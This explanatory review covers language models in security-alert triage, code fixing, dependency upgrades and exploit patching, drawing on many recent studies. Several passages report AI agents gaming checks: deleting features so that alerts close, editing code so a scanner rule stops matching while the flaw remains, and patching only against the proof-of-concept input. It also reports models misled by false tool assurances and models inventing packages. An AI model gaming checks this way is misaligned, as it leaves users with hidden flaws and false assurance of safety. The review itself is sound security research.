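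### Whether models check what the analyser tells them

A model that triages alerts relies on the analyser's information, which can be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models detect such errors. They used C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a dataset that contains each function before and after a security repair. Their own analyser listed the risky operations in each function, along with the checks that protected each one and those that were missing. A model then classified each function as vulnerable or safe.

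Liu and Gao kept the code the same and varied only the notes, in six conditions:

- no notes
- all the true notes
- only true notes about the operations that the repair affected
- only true notes about possible problems elsewhere in the function
- false assurances, which claimed that a vulnerable function contained the missing check
- false alarms, which claimed that a repaired function still lacked a check

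According to one false assurance, line 12 checked a value, but it only returned an error code. Reading the function carefully was enough to expose the false notes. The study covered 916 pairs of functions, eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies and 16,572 audits, each a single judgement of one function. The study did not test every model under every condition.

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only two percentage points in the two DeepSeek configurations that Liu and Gao tested this way, a change that could easily be due to chance. Limiting the notes to the relevant operations raised accuracy by four to six points, which was not statistically significant either.

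False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when given false assurances about them. Liu and Gao later added seven models, four of which had significant losses of 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, and they raised the share of repaired functions that deepseek-chat correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. The alarms seem to have led the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found.

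Accuracy can hide these effects. A model that calls almost every function vulnerable has little room to move further in that direction, whatever a false alarm claims. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

asymmetry = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

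P is the share of functions that received the verdict. The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second repaired ones. The result is zero if both kinds of false note have equal effect, and positive if false assurances have more. It averaged +0.16 over the seven later models (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24) and was positive for six of them. Liu and Gao chose this test before they ran those models, although no outside body recorded the date.

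The models could often have caught the false assurances. During the audits, deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in at least 80% of its answers but false assurances in only about 28%. When a separate prompt told it to check every claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So the main problem during the audits was that it had not checked the assurances against the code. But the same prompt led it to reject 45% of the true warnings, which is worrying for triage because a rejected warning may point to a real flaw.

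Liu and Gao then tried eight ways of presenting the notes. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only 7 points on new ones, which was not statistically significant. Checking each claim in a separate call, then showing the model which claims the code contradicted, was more reliable. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Another model, qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which could have been chance. The method doubles the number of calls to the model.

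One of ZeroFalse's published examples shows how a false assurance might enter real triage. Its notes list a web-text decoding step as a possible safeguard, although decoding does not prevent SQL injection. A model that accepted the note could dismiss a real flaw, unless the tool's list of false safeguards corrected the error. How often this happens is unknown, because Liu and Gao tested isolated functions, usually of at most 150 lines, with notes they wrote for the experiment. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and none could open other files.

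### Different verdicts on the same code

A model can judge the same code differently from one run to the next, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make its output repeatable. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of an agent that used GPT-5 mini to judge possible bugs. The runs produced 243 distinct findings in total, but each run reported only 125 to 147 of them. Of the 243, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

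*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports similar variation for several Claude models in a pipeline that checks and repairs generated code. Over ten runs on each of 26 prompts, the most common verdict came up about 81% of the time. On average, about 8 of the 26 prompts led to the same verdict in every run. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest agreement, and the best configuration was fully consistent on only 11 prompts.

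Models that search for flaws without a scanner's alerts also give varying results from run to run. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that no model gave consistent results across three runs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by the security company Snyk, 85% of the model findings that matched those of Snyk's scanner recurred in all five runs, compared with 14% of the other findings. Recurrence may therefore be a useful sign that a finding is real, though Snyk's scanner can also be wrong.

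A common remedy is to run the model three times and take the majority verdict, as Du and colleagues did. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) uses the same method for bugs in the Linux kernel, but its model only prepares the code for a static analyser, which makes the decision.

Suppose a model correctly keeps a certain real flaw in 80% of runs. If the runs are independent, a majority vote of three will keep it with probability 3(0.8)² − 2(0.8)³, or about 90%. A more cautious tool could dismiss an alert only when all three runs label it false, which would keep the flaw more than 99% of the time. But this rule would also leave more false alarms. If the model recognises a certain false alarm in 80% of runs, all three runs will label it false only 51% of the time.

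Voting does not correct a mistake that the model usually makes. If the model keeps the alert for a real flaw in 40% of runs, a majority vote over three runs will keep it 35% of the time.

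## Code fixes written for scanner alerts

When CodeQL raises a supported alert on a pull request, GitHub's Copilot Autofix automatically suggests a fix without requiring anyone to triage the alert first, so it can suggest fixes for false alarms too.

### What the model receives and returns

For each alert, GitHub assembles a prompt from four kinds of material:

- the alert itself, in SARIF format
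- short pieces of code around the source, the sink and every other location the alert mentions
- roughly the first ten lines of each file involved
- the help text for the CodeQL rule

For the faulty profile page, the model would receive the line that builds the SQL command, the code that takes the username from the web address, and the advice to use query parameters. The opening lines of a file are useful because they list its imported libraries, and a fix may need to import another. But the model might not receive a function elsewhere in the project that already rejects dangerous usernames.

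GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI* (2024) explains how the first version of its fix tool turned the model's answer into a patch. The model returned an explanation, its edits and a list of any new libraries. When GitHub asked for edits in the standard patch format, the model often got the line numbers wrong, so GitHub asked for "before" and "after" versions of each passage instead. A program then found the matching passage in the file, even if the model had copied the indentation or punctuation slightly wrong. To keep the model from making things up, GitHub allowed it to edit only code that appeared in the prompt.

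Other programs looked for syntax errors, undefined names and mismatched types. If the fix needed a new library, GitHub checked that the package existed and had no known vulnerabilities or malicious code. This check would catch a made-up package name, though perhaps not if someone had already published a package under that name.

GitHub also changes the model behind Copilot Autofix. GitHub's *About Copilot Autofix for code scanning* named OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in April 2026, and by July GitHub had switched to GPT-5.3-Codex, so test results from the spring may have been out of date by the summer.

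### GitHub's own tests and warnings

GitHub tests Copilot Autofix on more than 2,300 alerts from public projects. It applies each suggestion unedited, then reruns CodeQL and the project's tests. A suggestion passes if the alert disappears, CodeQL finds no new alerts or syntax errors, and the test results stay the same. GitHub also checks many of the suggestions that pass by hand.

GitHub says that many suggestions pass, and it reported in 2024 that its improvements had tripled the success rate, but it does not publish the rate itself. All the alerts in the test set concern code that the project's tests cover. In a project with few tests, a suggestion that breaks something is more likely to go unnoticed.

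GitHub acknowledges that a Copilot Autofix suggestion may be in the wrong place, change what the program does, leave some or all of the flaw, or add a new one. Two attempts at the same alert can produce different suggestions, or none. The model is less reliable with subtle logic errors and with data that passes through many files. Copilot Autofix does not attempt a fix if a file is too large for the prompt to include enough context, and it hides suggestions that fail GitHub's internal testing.

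A success rate based only on the suggestions that developers see would therefore leave out many of the hardest alerts. GitHub's *Copilot Autofix is available for more code scanning alerts* gives some idea of the gaps in coverage in early 2025. GitHub had improved coverage of a group of alert types that made up 29% of all CodeQL alerts. Fixes for these types rose by 270%, but the number of alerts with an available fix rose by only 8% overall. If the whole increase came from these types, they made up about 3% of available fixes before the change and still only about 10% afterwards.

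### Agents that write the fix

The agentic version, which GitHub previewed in July 2026, can look beyond the code around the alert. In the Fuseki example, an agent could find the lookup that already blocks unknown dataset names. The agent also follows any instructions the project has written for Copilot, and it can fix several alerts in one pull request. In the pull request, it explains why the change closes the alert and lists the checks it ran.

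The agent also accepts alerts from other companies' scanners, but its check is weaker for these. GitHub announced that the agent reruns "the original analysis", but its documentation describes only a rerun of CodeQL. The documentation also does not guarantee the quality of fixes for third-party alerts. If Semgrep raised the alert, CodeQL may return a clean result only because it has no rule for that flaw.

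Microsoft's *Copilot Autofix for code scanning* describes a related product for Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for hosting code. Here too, an agent writes the change and opens a pull request, but it writes no fix if it classifies the alert as a false positive. Unlike GitHub's agent, it does not handle alerts from custom rules or other scanners. Microsoft tells developers to check that the change resolves the alert and causes no new problems.

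*CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a research tool that also classifies each warning before trying to repair it. It works with SonarQube, a static analyser that covers code quality as well as security. The main weakness of Sorald, an older tool that uses fixed recipes, was how few warnings it covered. It has recipes for 30 of SonarQube's 479 default rules and could process only 62 of 1,000 warnings from Java projects. Sorald produced plausible fixes for 69% of those 62, and CodeCureAgent produced them for all 62.

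### How an alert can disappear while the flaw remains

Suppose a website lets visitors test whether a server is online. The application adds the address that the visitor types to a command, then passes the command to the shell, the program through which the operating system accepts typed commands:

`subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)`

A visitor who enters `example.com; ls` makes the website's server run a second command, which lists its files. Semgrep has a rule called `subprocess-shell-true` that looks for the setting `shell=True` in calls like this one. A fixing tool might suggest:

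`subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", "ping -c 1 " + host])`

The setting is gone, so the rule no longer matches and the alert closes. But `sh` is a shell, and it receives the same text as before, so the attack still works. The project's tests will also pass, because the program's behavior hasn't changed. Another rule might flag the new line, but only if the scanner has one and the team has switched it on.

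A real repair runs `ping` without a shell and passes the address as a separate item:

`subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", "--", host])`

`ping` now treats all of `example.com; ls` as a single, invalid address, so no second command runs. The two hyphens stop `ping` from treating an address that starts with a hyphen as an option.

Rerunning the rule is still worthwhile because it catches edits that leave the original pattern in place. But it gives the same clean result for both of these edits, so an agent that stops when the alert closes could stop at either one. Entering `example.com; ls` again would distinguish them.

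Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how far code without alerts differs from secure code. They had three models write Python programs for 73 tasks that tend to produce alerts. In one method, the model received alerts from Bandit, a Python scanner, and revised its program for up to five rounds. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each program worked and whether it was secure.

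| Model | Working with no alerts: first draft | After revision | Working and secure: first draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 18% | 45% | 32% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19% | 47% | 35% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10% | 54% | 53% | 66% |

After revision, code from all three models did much better on scanner alerts, but only DeepSeek's code became more secure. The other two models' code became slightly less secure, though those declines could be due to chance. Lunghi and colleagues found the same pattern across four methods that used a scanner. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all 12 combinations of method and model, but the share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only 2.

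Hidden flaws are only part of the explanation. Between 39% and 52% of the working programs with alerts were already secure, so removing those alerts did not improve security, and many revisions broke the program. With a method that interrupted the model as soon as an alert appeared, 9% to 12% of cases ended with a working program that no longer triggered the alert but was still insecure. That range is an upper limit on how often a flaw was hidden, because some of those programs may have been insecure for an unrelated reason.

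The security judgements are uncertain. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33, and GPT-5.1's labels matched each expert's on just under three-quarters of the 50.

Agents sometimes clear an alert by deleting the feature that caused it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules, such as console output where the project forbids it, in 25 pull requests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, tried to repair each pull request five times with each of three models, using findings from a commercial checker. Out of 125 runs per model, it removed the defect by deleting or emptying a new file, or by undoing a rename, in 19 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, 29 with Sonnet 5.5 and 17 with Fable 5.1. When the checker also warned about missing files, the counts fell to 7, 2 and 0.

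These defects were not security flaws, and Wynter's company sells the checker. But a security scanner would also stop reporting a flaw if the file containing it no longer existed. The project's tests might not reveal the loss if nobody had written tests for the new feature yet.

### How many flaws the models repaired

In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, Fu, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a scanner's warnings help a model repair code. They used three prompts to ask Copilot Chat, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, to repair 90 Python and JavaScript snippets that Copilot had written. The snippets contained 295 security weaknesses. The built-in `/fix` command removed 19.3% of them, a prompt to find and fix any weakness removed 31.8%, and a prompt that included the scanners' warnings removed 55.5%.

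The results varied greatly with the type of weakness:

| Weakness | Cases | Fixed without warnings | Fixed with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers | 55 | 13 | 54 |
| Passwords written into the code | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in a visitor's browser) | 30 | 16 | 21 |
| Path traversal (input reaches files outside the intended folder) | 13 | 0 | 2 |
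| Code injection (the program runs input as code) | 42 | 6 | 6 |
| Command injection (as in the `ping` example) | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Fixes for predictable random numbers account for about 60% of the improvement from adding warnings. The usual fix is to call a different library function, so little work remains once a warning identifies the faulty line. Many of these weaknesses were in games, where a predictable number may do no harm. The warnings made no difference to fixes for the two injection types that let an attacker run code or commands.

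Fu and colleagues checked the repairs by rerunning the same scanners, so the 55.5% is the share that passed the scan, and some of those repairs may still be incorrect. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the counts for individual weakness types give an overall success rate of 63%.

Results from Lunghi and colleagues suggest that a newer model can handle some of the harder repairs. When Semgrep warned about `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash produced a working and secure program in 21 of 33 cases and broke none. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 and broke 23. Command injection remained difficult even for DeepSeek, which succeeded in 4 of 45 cases and broke 5, although some of the remaining programs needed no repair.

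In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) checked repairs by hand as well as with scanners. The code came from the developers' conversations with ChatGPT described earlier. Scanners and human reviewers had identified the flaws, but the models received only the code and a request to find and fix any security problems. The results therefore do not show how well the models would use a scanner's warnings.

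| Model | Date of test | Flaws | Detected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2024 | 32 | 18 | 17 (53%) |
| GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | 56 | 46 | 42 (75%) |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 56 | 44 | 44 (79%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 56 | 45 | 43 (77%) |

The second test included new code, so the overall percentages are not directly comparable, but 28 flaws appear in both tests. According to the detailed results, GPT-4o fixed 14 of these, while the later models fixed between 21 and 23. However, GPT-5 failed to fix two buffer overflows that GPT-4o had fixed.

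GPT-5 detected 44 flaws and fixed 43 of them. It also fixed one it had not detected, perhaps as a side effect of another change. A correct explanation from a model therefore doesn't guarantee a correct patch.

Manual review can catch a hidden flaw that a scanner would miss, but many of the incomplete snippets would not compile, so nobody could run them to confirm that a repair worked. At least one scanner had also found each flaw, which may make these flaws easier than average.

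None of these studies tested Copilot Autofix, and there appears to be no published independent test of either version. Fu and colleagues used a general chat assistant running on an older model. Wynter compared the commercial checker with Copilot code review, a different GitHub product. GitHub records how often developers accept a suggestion unchanged, but acceptance does not prove that a fix is correct. People outside GitHub therefore do not know what share of Copilot Autofix's fixes are correct, and GitHub may not know either, because its automated tests do not directly check that the flaw is gone.

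### When repeated revision adds flaws

An agent that keeps editing until an alert closes gets several attempts at the repair, but each one can add a flaw. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested how repeated revision affects code that starts out secure. They gave GPT-4o ten C and Java samples in which scanners and experts had found no flaws. The model revised each sample ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, with no human correction in between. Scanners and human reviewers then examined all 400 versions.

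| Instruction | Flaws found | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster | 124 | 37 |
| Make it better, with no details | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The average version had 2.1 flaws in the early rounds and 6.2 in the last three. In one series where the goal was speed, GPT-4o first removed a check on the size of a memory request, and by the seventh round it had written its own memory system with several serious flaws. Shukla and colleagues also report a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds. Since the original code had no known flaws, that percentage must be relative to a later version.

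Requests for more security, which are the closest to what a fixing tool does, led to by far the fewest flaws, but they still led to some. GPT-4o sometimes replaced standard encryption functions with its own, or added layers of protection that did not work together properly. In this experiment, the model kept changing code that had no known flaw to repair, much as a tool does when it tries to fix a false alarm.

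*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) found a similar problem in 96 series of revisions by GPT-4o. Even when the prompts asked for stronger security, the degradation rate was 28.6%. Some revisions removed input checks, and others caused resource leaks, where a program fails to release memory or files it has finished using. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), a study of code that configures servers and networks, cites another evaluation in which repairs introduced new vulnerabilities.

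GPT-4o dates from 2024, and more recent results are mixed. In one method that Lunghi and colleagues tested, a model repeatedly criticised and revised its own program without a scanner. This raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that both worked and were secure from 53% to 64%. For Qwen2.5-72B, that share fell from 35% to 26%, though the drop was not statistically significant. The revisions raised Qwen's share of secure programs from 42% to 55% but lowered its share of working programs from 83% to 58%.

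## Advice to upgrade or replace a dependency

When a flaw is in an outside library, the library's maintainers have often already fixed it in a later release. The scanner's advice is then a version number to upgrade to. A developer who follows it also gets every other change made between the two versions.

### How a scanner picks a version

A dependency scanner compares each library's ecosystem (such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript), name and exact version with advisories, which are notices that announce vulnerabilities and list the affected versions. If an advisory covers versions of a library from 1.2.0 up to but not including 1.3.5, a project that uses version 1.3.1 gets an alert and advice to upgrade to 1.3.5.

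Dependabot's alerts come from advisories that GitHub has reviewed. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) counted 10,492 reviewed advisories for 2026 by 23 September, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the previous three years.

The scanner's package list may be incomplete because many projects declare only the libraries they use directly, often with a version range such as "2.0 or later". A lock file records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, which are the libraries that other libraries need. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) tested two listing tools on gym, a Python project from OpenAI that declared 15 dependencies. Both tools found only the 5 declared with an exact version, but each found 32 after the researchers generated a lock file.

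### Disagreement between scanners

Zhou and colleagues ran two popular scanners on projects' lock files and got similar totals, with 5,615 vulnerabilities from Grype and 5,555 from Trivy. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the same two scanners gave widely different counts for the same software.

Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, took package lists out of the comparison by giving five tools and services identical packages and versions. They compared the findings with 1,000 entries from OSV, a public vulnerability database:

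| Tool or service | OSV entries found | Findings not in OSV |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 961 | 326 |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 948 | 931 |
| Dependency-Track | 907 | 322 |
| Snyk | 902 | 496 |
| OSS Index | 614 | 237 |

A finding outside OSV may still be correct, because OSV may lack a real vulnerability or add it late. The 1,000 entries involve only 189 distinct CVEs, so a tool that misses one CVE can lose many points.

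Scanners sometimes disagree because older databases identify a flawed product by its vendor and product name, and each scanner has to work out which package that means. Scanners also differ on whether a version range includes a test release such as 1.4.0-beta. Copied code is even harder to handle, and *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) found that scanners treated vulnerable code inconsistently when it appeared under another component's name.

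The advisory can also be wrong about which releases contain the flaw. *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* (2025) tested tools that try to identify these releases automatically. The best one found the full set of affected versions for fewer than half of the vulnerabilities, and it missed at least one affected version for more than 30%. These figures apply to the tools, and the error rate of published advisories may be quite different. But if an advisory names a fixed version that still contains the flaw, a developer can follow the advice and remain exposed even though the alert has closed.

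### Vulnerable code that the project never uses

Zhou and colleagues checked 113 alerts from 16 projects by hand and confirmed only 9, so 92% were false by their standard. Twelve of the projects had no confirmed vulnerability. In one Ruby project, ten alerts concerned activesupport, a large general-purpose library. Almost all the flaws involved attacks through web requests, and the project never loaded the affected parts.

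This result is compatible with Trivy's good score in the table. Mandl and colleagues counted an alert as correct if the project had a vulnerable version of the dependency, while Zhou and colleagues also required the project to use the vulnerable code. The second standard is closer to what a developer needs to know, but 113 alerts are a small sample.

Reachability analysis tries to apply the second standard automatically by tracing which functions the program can call. When Zhou and colleagues checked whether each project used the functions named in the advisories, 42 alerts remained, including all 9 confirmed ones, and precision rose from 8% to 21%. In a separate test on 12 Go projects, an automated version of this check cut the number of alerts from 121 to 31. Go's vulnerability database lists the affected functions in machine-readable form, but most advisories for other languages do not.

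However, *VEX-Bench* (2026) tested two reachability tools on 30 Go cases and found that they couldn't reliably separate affected projects from unaffected ones. In 70% of their false alerts, the vulnerable code was unreachable. Even reachable code may be harmless in practice. In an example from *SCARVA* (2026), the MongoDB database can reach vulnerable code in a compression library but never selects that library in its default configuration.

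Mistaking vulnerable code for unused code is more dangerous than the reverse, and it can happen when a link is missing from the traced calls. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) checks for this error by running the program. If a function judged unreachable runs, the judgment was wrong, but a function that doesn't run in the tests might still run in normal use.

An upgrade for an unused flaw can break the project just as easily as an upgrade for a serious one.

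### An upgrade that closes the CVE and breaks the program

Suppose a website makes thumbnails of uploaded photos with version 1.8 of an invented Python library, `shrinkpic`. A new CVE describes a flaw in every version below 2.0 that lets a specially made photo run an attacker's code on the server. The scanner recommends 2.0, and its pull request changes one line in the project's list of packages, from `shrinkpic==1.8` to `shrinkpic==2.0`.

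The website's own code contains this line, which gives the width and then the height:

`thumb = shrinkpic.resize(photo, 200, 100)`

In version 2.0, the function expects the two numbers as a pair:

`thumb = shrinkpic.resize(photo, (200, 100))`

The old line now passes one value too many, so the website fails with a Python error whenever it tries to make a thumbnail. The upgrade has removed the vulnerability and closed the alert, but by the definitions used here, the advice is harmful unless it also changes that line. A test that made a thumbnail would reveal the problem, but in a project without one, every check could pass.

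Some changes cause no error. If version 2.0 had swapped the order of width and height, the old line would still run but produce thumbnails of the wrong shape. A test that checked only whether a picture appeared would pass.

Upgrades can break real projects. *Byam* (2025) describes one, called billy, that no longer built after a graphics library was upgraded from version 1.0 to 2.2. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) notes that Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, change the version but leave someone else to fix the resulting errors. A language model could attempt the fix, but according to *DepRepair* (2026), the information it needs is often in the library's release notes rather than in the project.

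Another library can block the upgrade of an indirect dependency. Suppose the website never calls `shrinkpic` itself but uses a gallery library that requires a version below 2.0. The scanner still raises the alert, but the package manager, the program that installs libraries, cannot satisfy both the scanner's advice and the gallery's limit. The website's developers can wait for a new release of the gallery, replace it, or override its limit and risk breaking it.

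In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write Python code for 1,000 programming questions and name a version for each library. Between 84 and 249 of each model's programs failed to install because their libraries had conflicting requirements. The models had chosen those versions from memory, so upgrades recommended by a scanner may conflict less often.

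How often a safe upgrade requires a new major version, such as a move from 1.9 to 2.0, depends on what counts as safe. Maintainers often save incompatible changes for major versions. For 95% of the vulnerable versions that Wang and colleagues studied, no release within the same major version was free of known CVEs. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the distance to the first patched release, which required a major upgrade for 13% of the vulnerable versions chosen by people and 37% of those chosen by coding agents.

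### Whether developers accept Dependabot's advice

The most detailed merge rates for Dependabot's security updates are several years old. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) found that developers merged 74.5% of its security pull requests, compared with 65.4% in an earlier study of a preview version. The rates may differ because the studies chose different projects. Security updates took longer to merge than routine ones.

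More recent evidence comes from nf-core, a community that builds scientific data pipelines. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) found that Dependabot's pull requests had about three times the odds of being closed without being merged, after adjustment for other features of the request. Renovate's had less than a third of the odds. These figures cover routine updates as well as security fixes, and a pull request may have been closed because a newer release came out.

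It is hard to tell from merge rates why developers refuse an update. *Fixing Outside the Box* (2025) sorted the reasons for rejecting proposed security fixes in 1,486 issues into 17 categories. One category was fixes that disrupted existing functionality, as when a changed release number made a build fail. The researchers excluded another 3,014 issues because nobody had given a reason for the rejection. Many of the proposed fixes did not involve dependencies.

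### Language models that invent versions

Dependabot looks up the patched version, whereas a language model that can't look it up has to rely on its training data. In *From Guesswork to Grounded*, the software security company Sonatype asked GPT-5 to recommend versions for 36,870 packages in business applications. Almost 28% of the recommended versions did not exist. GPT-5 invented 47% of the versions it said it had low confidence in, but under 2% of those it said it had high confidence in. However, it expressed high confidence in fewer than 4% of cases.

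The rate of invented versions has since fallen. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* compared seven models released between February 2025 and February 2026. The older models invented about one in four of the versions they recommended, and the best of the newer ones about one in sixteen. Over the same period, the share of answers that advised no change rose from about 17% to 33%. Sonatype, which sells a service that recommends versions, presents this caution as a risk, although 93% to 95% of the no-change answers concerned versions with no known vulnerabilities. The rest left known flaws in place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro both advised keeping the same 356 packages with serious vulnerabilities.

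When Wang and colleagues asked models to give a version beside each library, about 11% of library uses did not match any published release. Several models recommended version 4.8.0 of the image library opencv-python, whose real releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.76. An invented version is usually inconvenient but not dangerous, because the installation fails.

A recommended version can exist and still make a project less secure. In Sonatype's first study, GPT-5's recommendations made 345 components less secure and included releases of two packages that attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency. Singla and colleagues examined 117,062 dependency changes in real projects and found that coding agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.5% of additions and updates, compared with 1.6% for people. A patched version was available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices.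 The agents and people may have had different tasks, so the gap doesn't establish that agents choose less carefully.

### Language models that invent packages

An invented package name is more dangerous than an invented version. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers could collect the names that models invent most often and publish malicious packages under those names in advance.

The best-known measurements of how often models recommend packages that don't exist come from Spracklen and colleagues, who examined more than 576,000 code samples. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models, and 21.7% of those recommended by open models, did not exist. Djire and colleagues argue that such tests can exaggerate the problem,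 because modules that come with a programming language do not appear in its package registry, so a simple lookup counts them as invented. In their own tests, this mistake inflated the rate for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

Newer models can still invent packages, especially when the question contains a false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a request for help with `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package that does not exist, fooled 16 of 17 models. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest rate of invention in the study, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft. That package was supposed to remove dangerous code from users' input, so a developer trying to fix a vulnerability could have installed an attacker's program if the attacker had registered the name.

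### Whether a live registry helps

Models make far fewer errors in choosing versions when they have current package data. Wang and colleagues first told the models to avoid versions with known CVEs, which made little difference. When they instead gave the models a list of the safest available versions, the share of GPT-5.4's programs with a vulnerable library fell from 46% to 11%. On a second set of tasks, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs that passed their tests rose from 7% to 46%, mainly because the libraries could now be installed. Some risk remained because certain libraries had no release free of CVEs, and the models sometimes added libraries that were not on the list.

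Sonatype tested a live lookup tool on 397 difficult packages. With the tool, the small model GPT-5 Nano invented 6.8% of versions, down from 88.9%. Without it, the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 invented 32%. Sonatype had chosen more than half of the packages because Nano had previously invented versions for them, which exaggerates the improvement. It also didn't test the larger models with the tool.

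Results for package names are weaker. Djire and colleagues added information from package registries to the prompts of eight small models in four programming languages, and the rate of invented packages fell in only 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Choosing a package is more open-ended than choosing a version of a known one, and a small model may fail to use the added information.

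A program can check the model's final answer against the registry and reject any name or version that is missing. But that check would have accepted the two altered packages in Sonatype's study, because both releases had been published. As a precaution, Dependabot's cooldown setting delays updates to newly released versions so that others have time to discover problems. However, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) found two projects in which an unsupported cooldown setting had stopped Dependabot from running.

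## Fixes that stop the exploit without repairing the flaw

When a proof of concept (PoC) exists, a fixing tool can test its patch by running the PoC again. This is a stronger check than rerunning the scanner, and it would have caught the `ping` edit that still used a shell. But a PoC is only one input, and a plausible but incorrect patch can block that input while leaving the flaw in place.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a patch can pass by skipping the code that crashes, disabling a feature or special-casing the PoC's input. The paper argues that a fix that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature is worse than no fix, because it gives false assurance. That may be too strong if attackers are already using that exact exploit, but closing the report does make people less likely to look at the code again.

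### An error in the compiler, a crash in the virtual machine

mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, describe how an AI agent patched CVE-2022-1276, a flaw that begins in the compiler but crashes the virtual machine.

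The compiler and the virtual machine must use the same method to pass arguments, the values that a program hands to a function. If a call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own slot. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them all into an array, a kind of list, which takes up a single slot. The virtual machine counts the arguments to determine which method the compiler used.

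In some assignments, two extra values take up slots beside the ordinary arguments. The compiler should then start packing the ordinary arguments into an array when there are 13 of them, since 13 + 2 = 15. It set the limit to 13 in one place, but a later check still used 14, so it left exactly 13 arguments unpacked. Because the count was 15, the virtual machine expected an array and treated an ordinary value as the array's address. It then read memory it should not have accessed, and the program crashed.

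mruby's developers corrected the check in the compiler. The agent left the compiler alone and added a test in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, to see whether the value really was an array. The two patches have different effects on calls with 13 ordinary arguments:

| Call | Agent's patch | Developers' patch |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns to part of a string, and the first argument is not an array (the PoC) | No crash | Arguments packed correctly |
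| Assigns to part of an array | Still reads the wrong memory | Arguments packed correctly |
| Assigns to part of a string, and the first argument happens to be an array | No crash, but a wrong result | Arguments packed correctly |

The array assignment still fails because the virtual machine has several routines for reading arguments, and the agent protected only one. The patch is also harmful because an array given as the first argument passes the agent's new test, and the virtual machine then unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list, so the program silently continues with the wrong values.

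### Why agents patch the place where the program crashed

The mruby flaw is one of 300 in SEC-bench, a test set of C and C++ flaws in which a patch passes if it stops the proof-of-concept exploit. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, passed 97.3% of the tasks. 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions in progress when the program crashed. That is often the right place for a repair, but in 92 of the tasks the developers had made theirs outside the crash stack, and Codex still changed a function on the stack in 64% of those.

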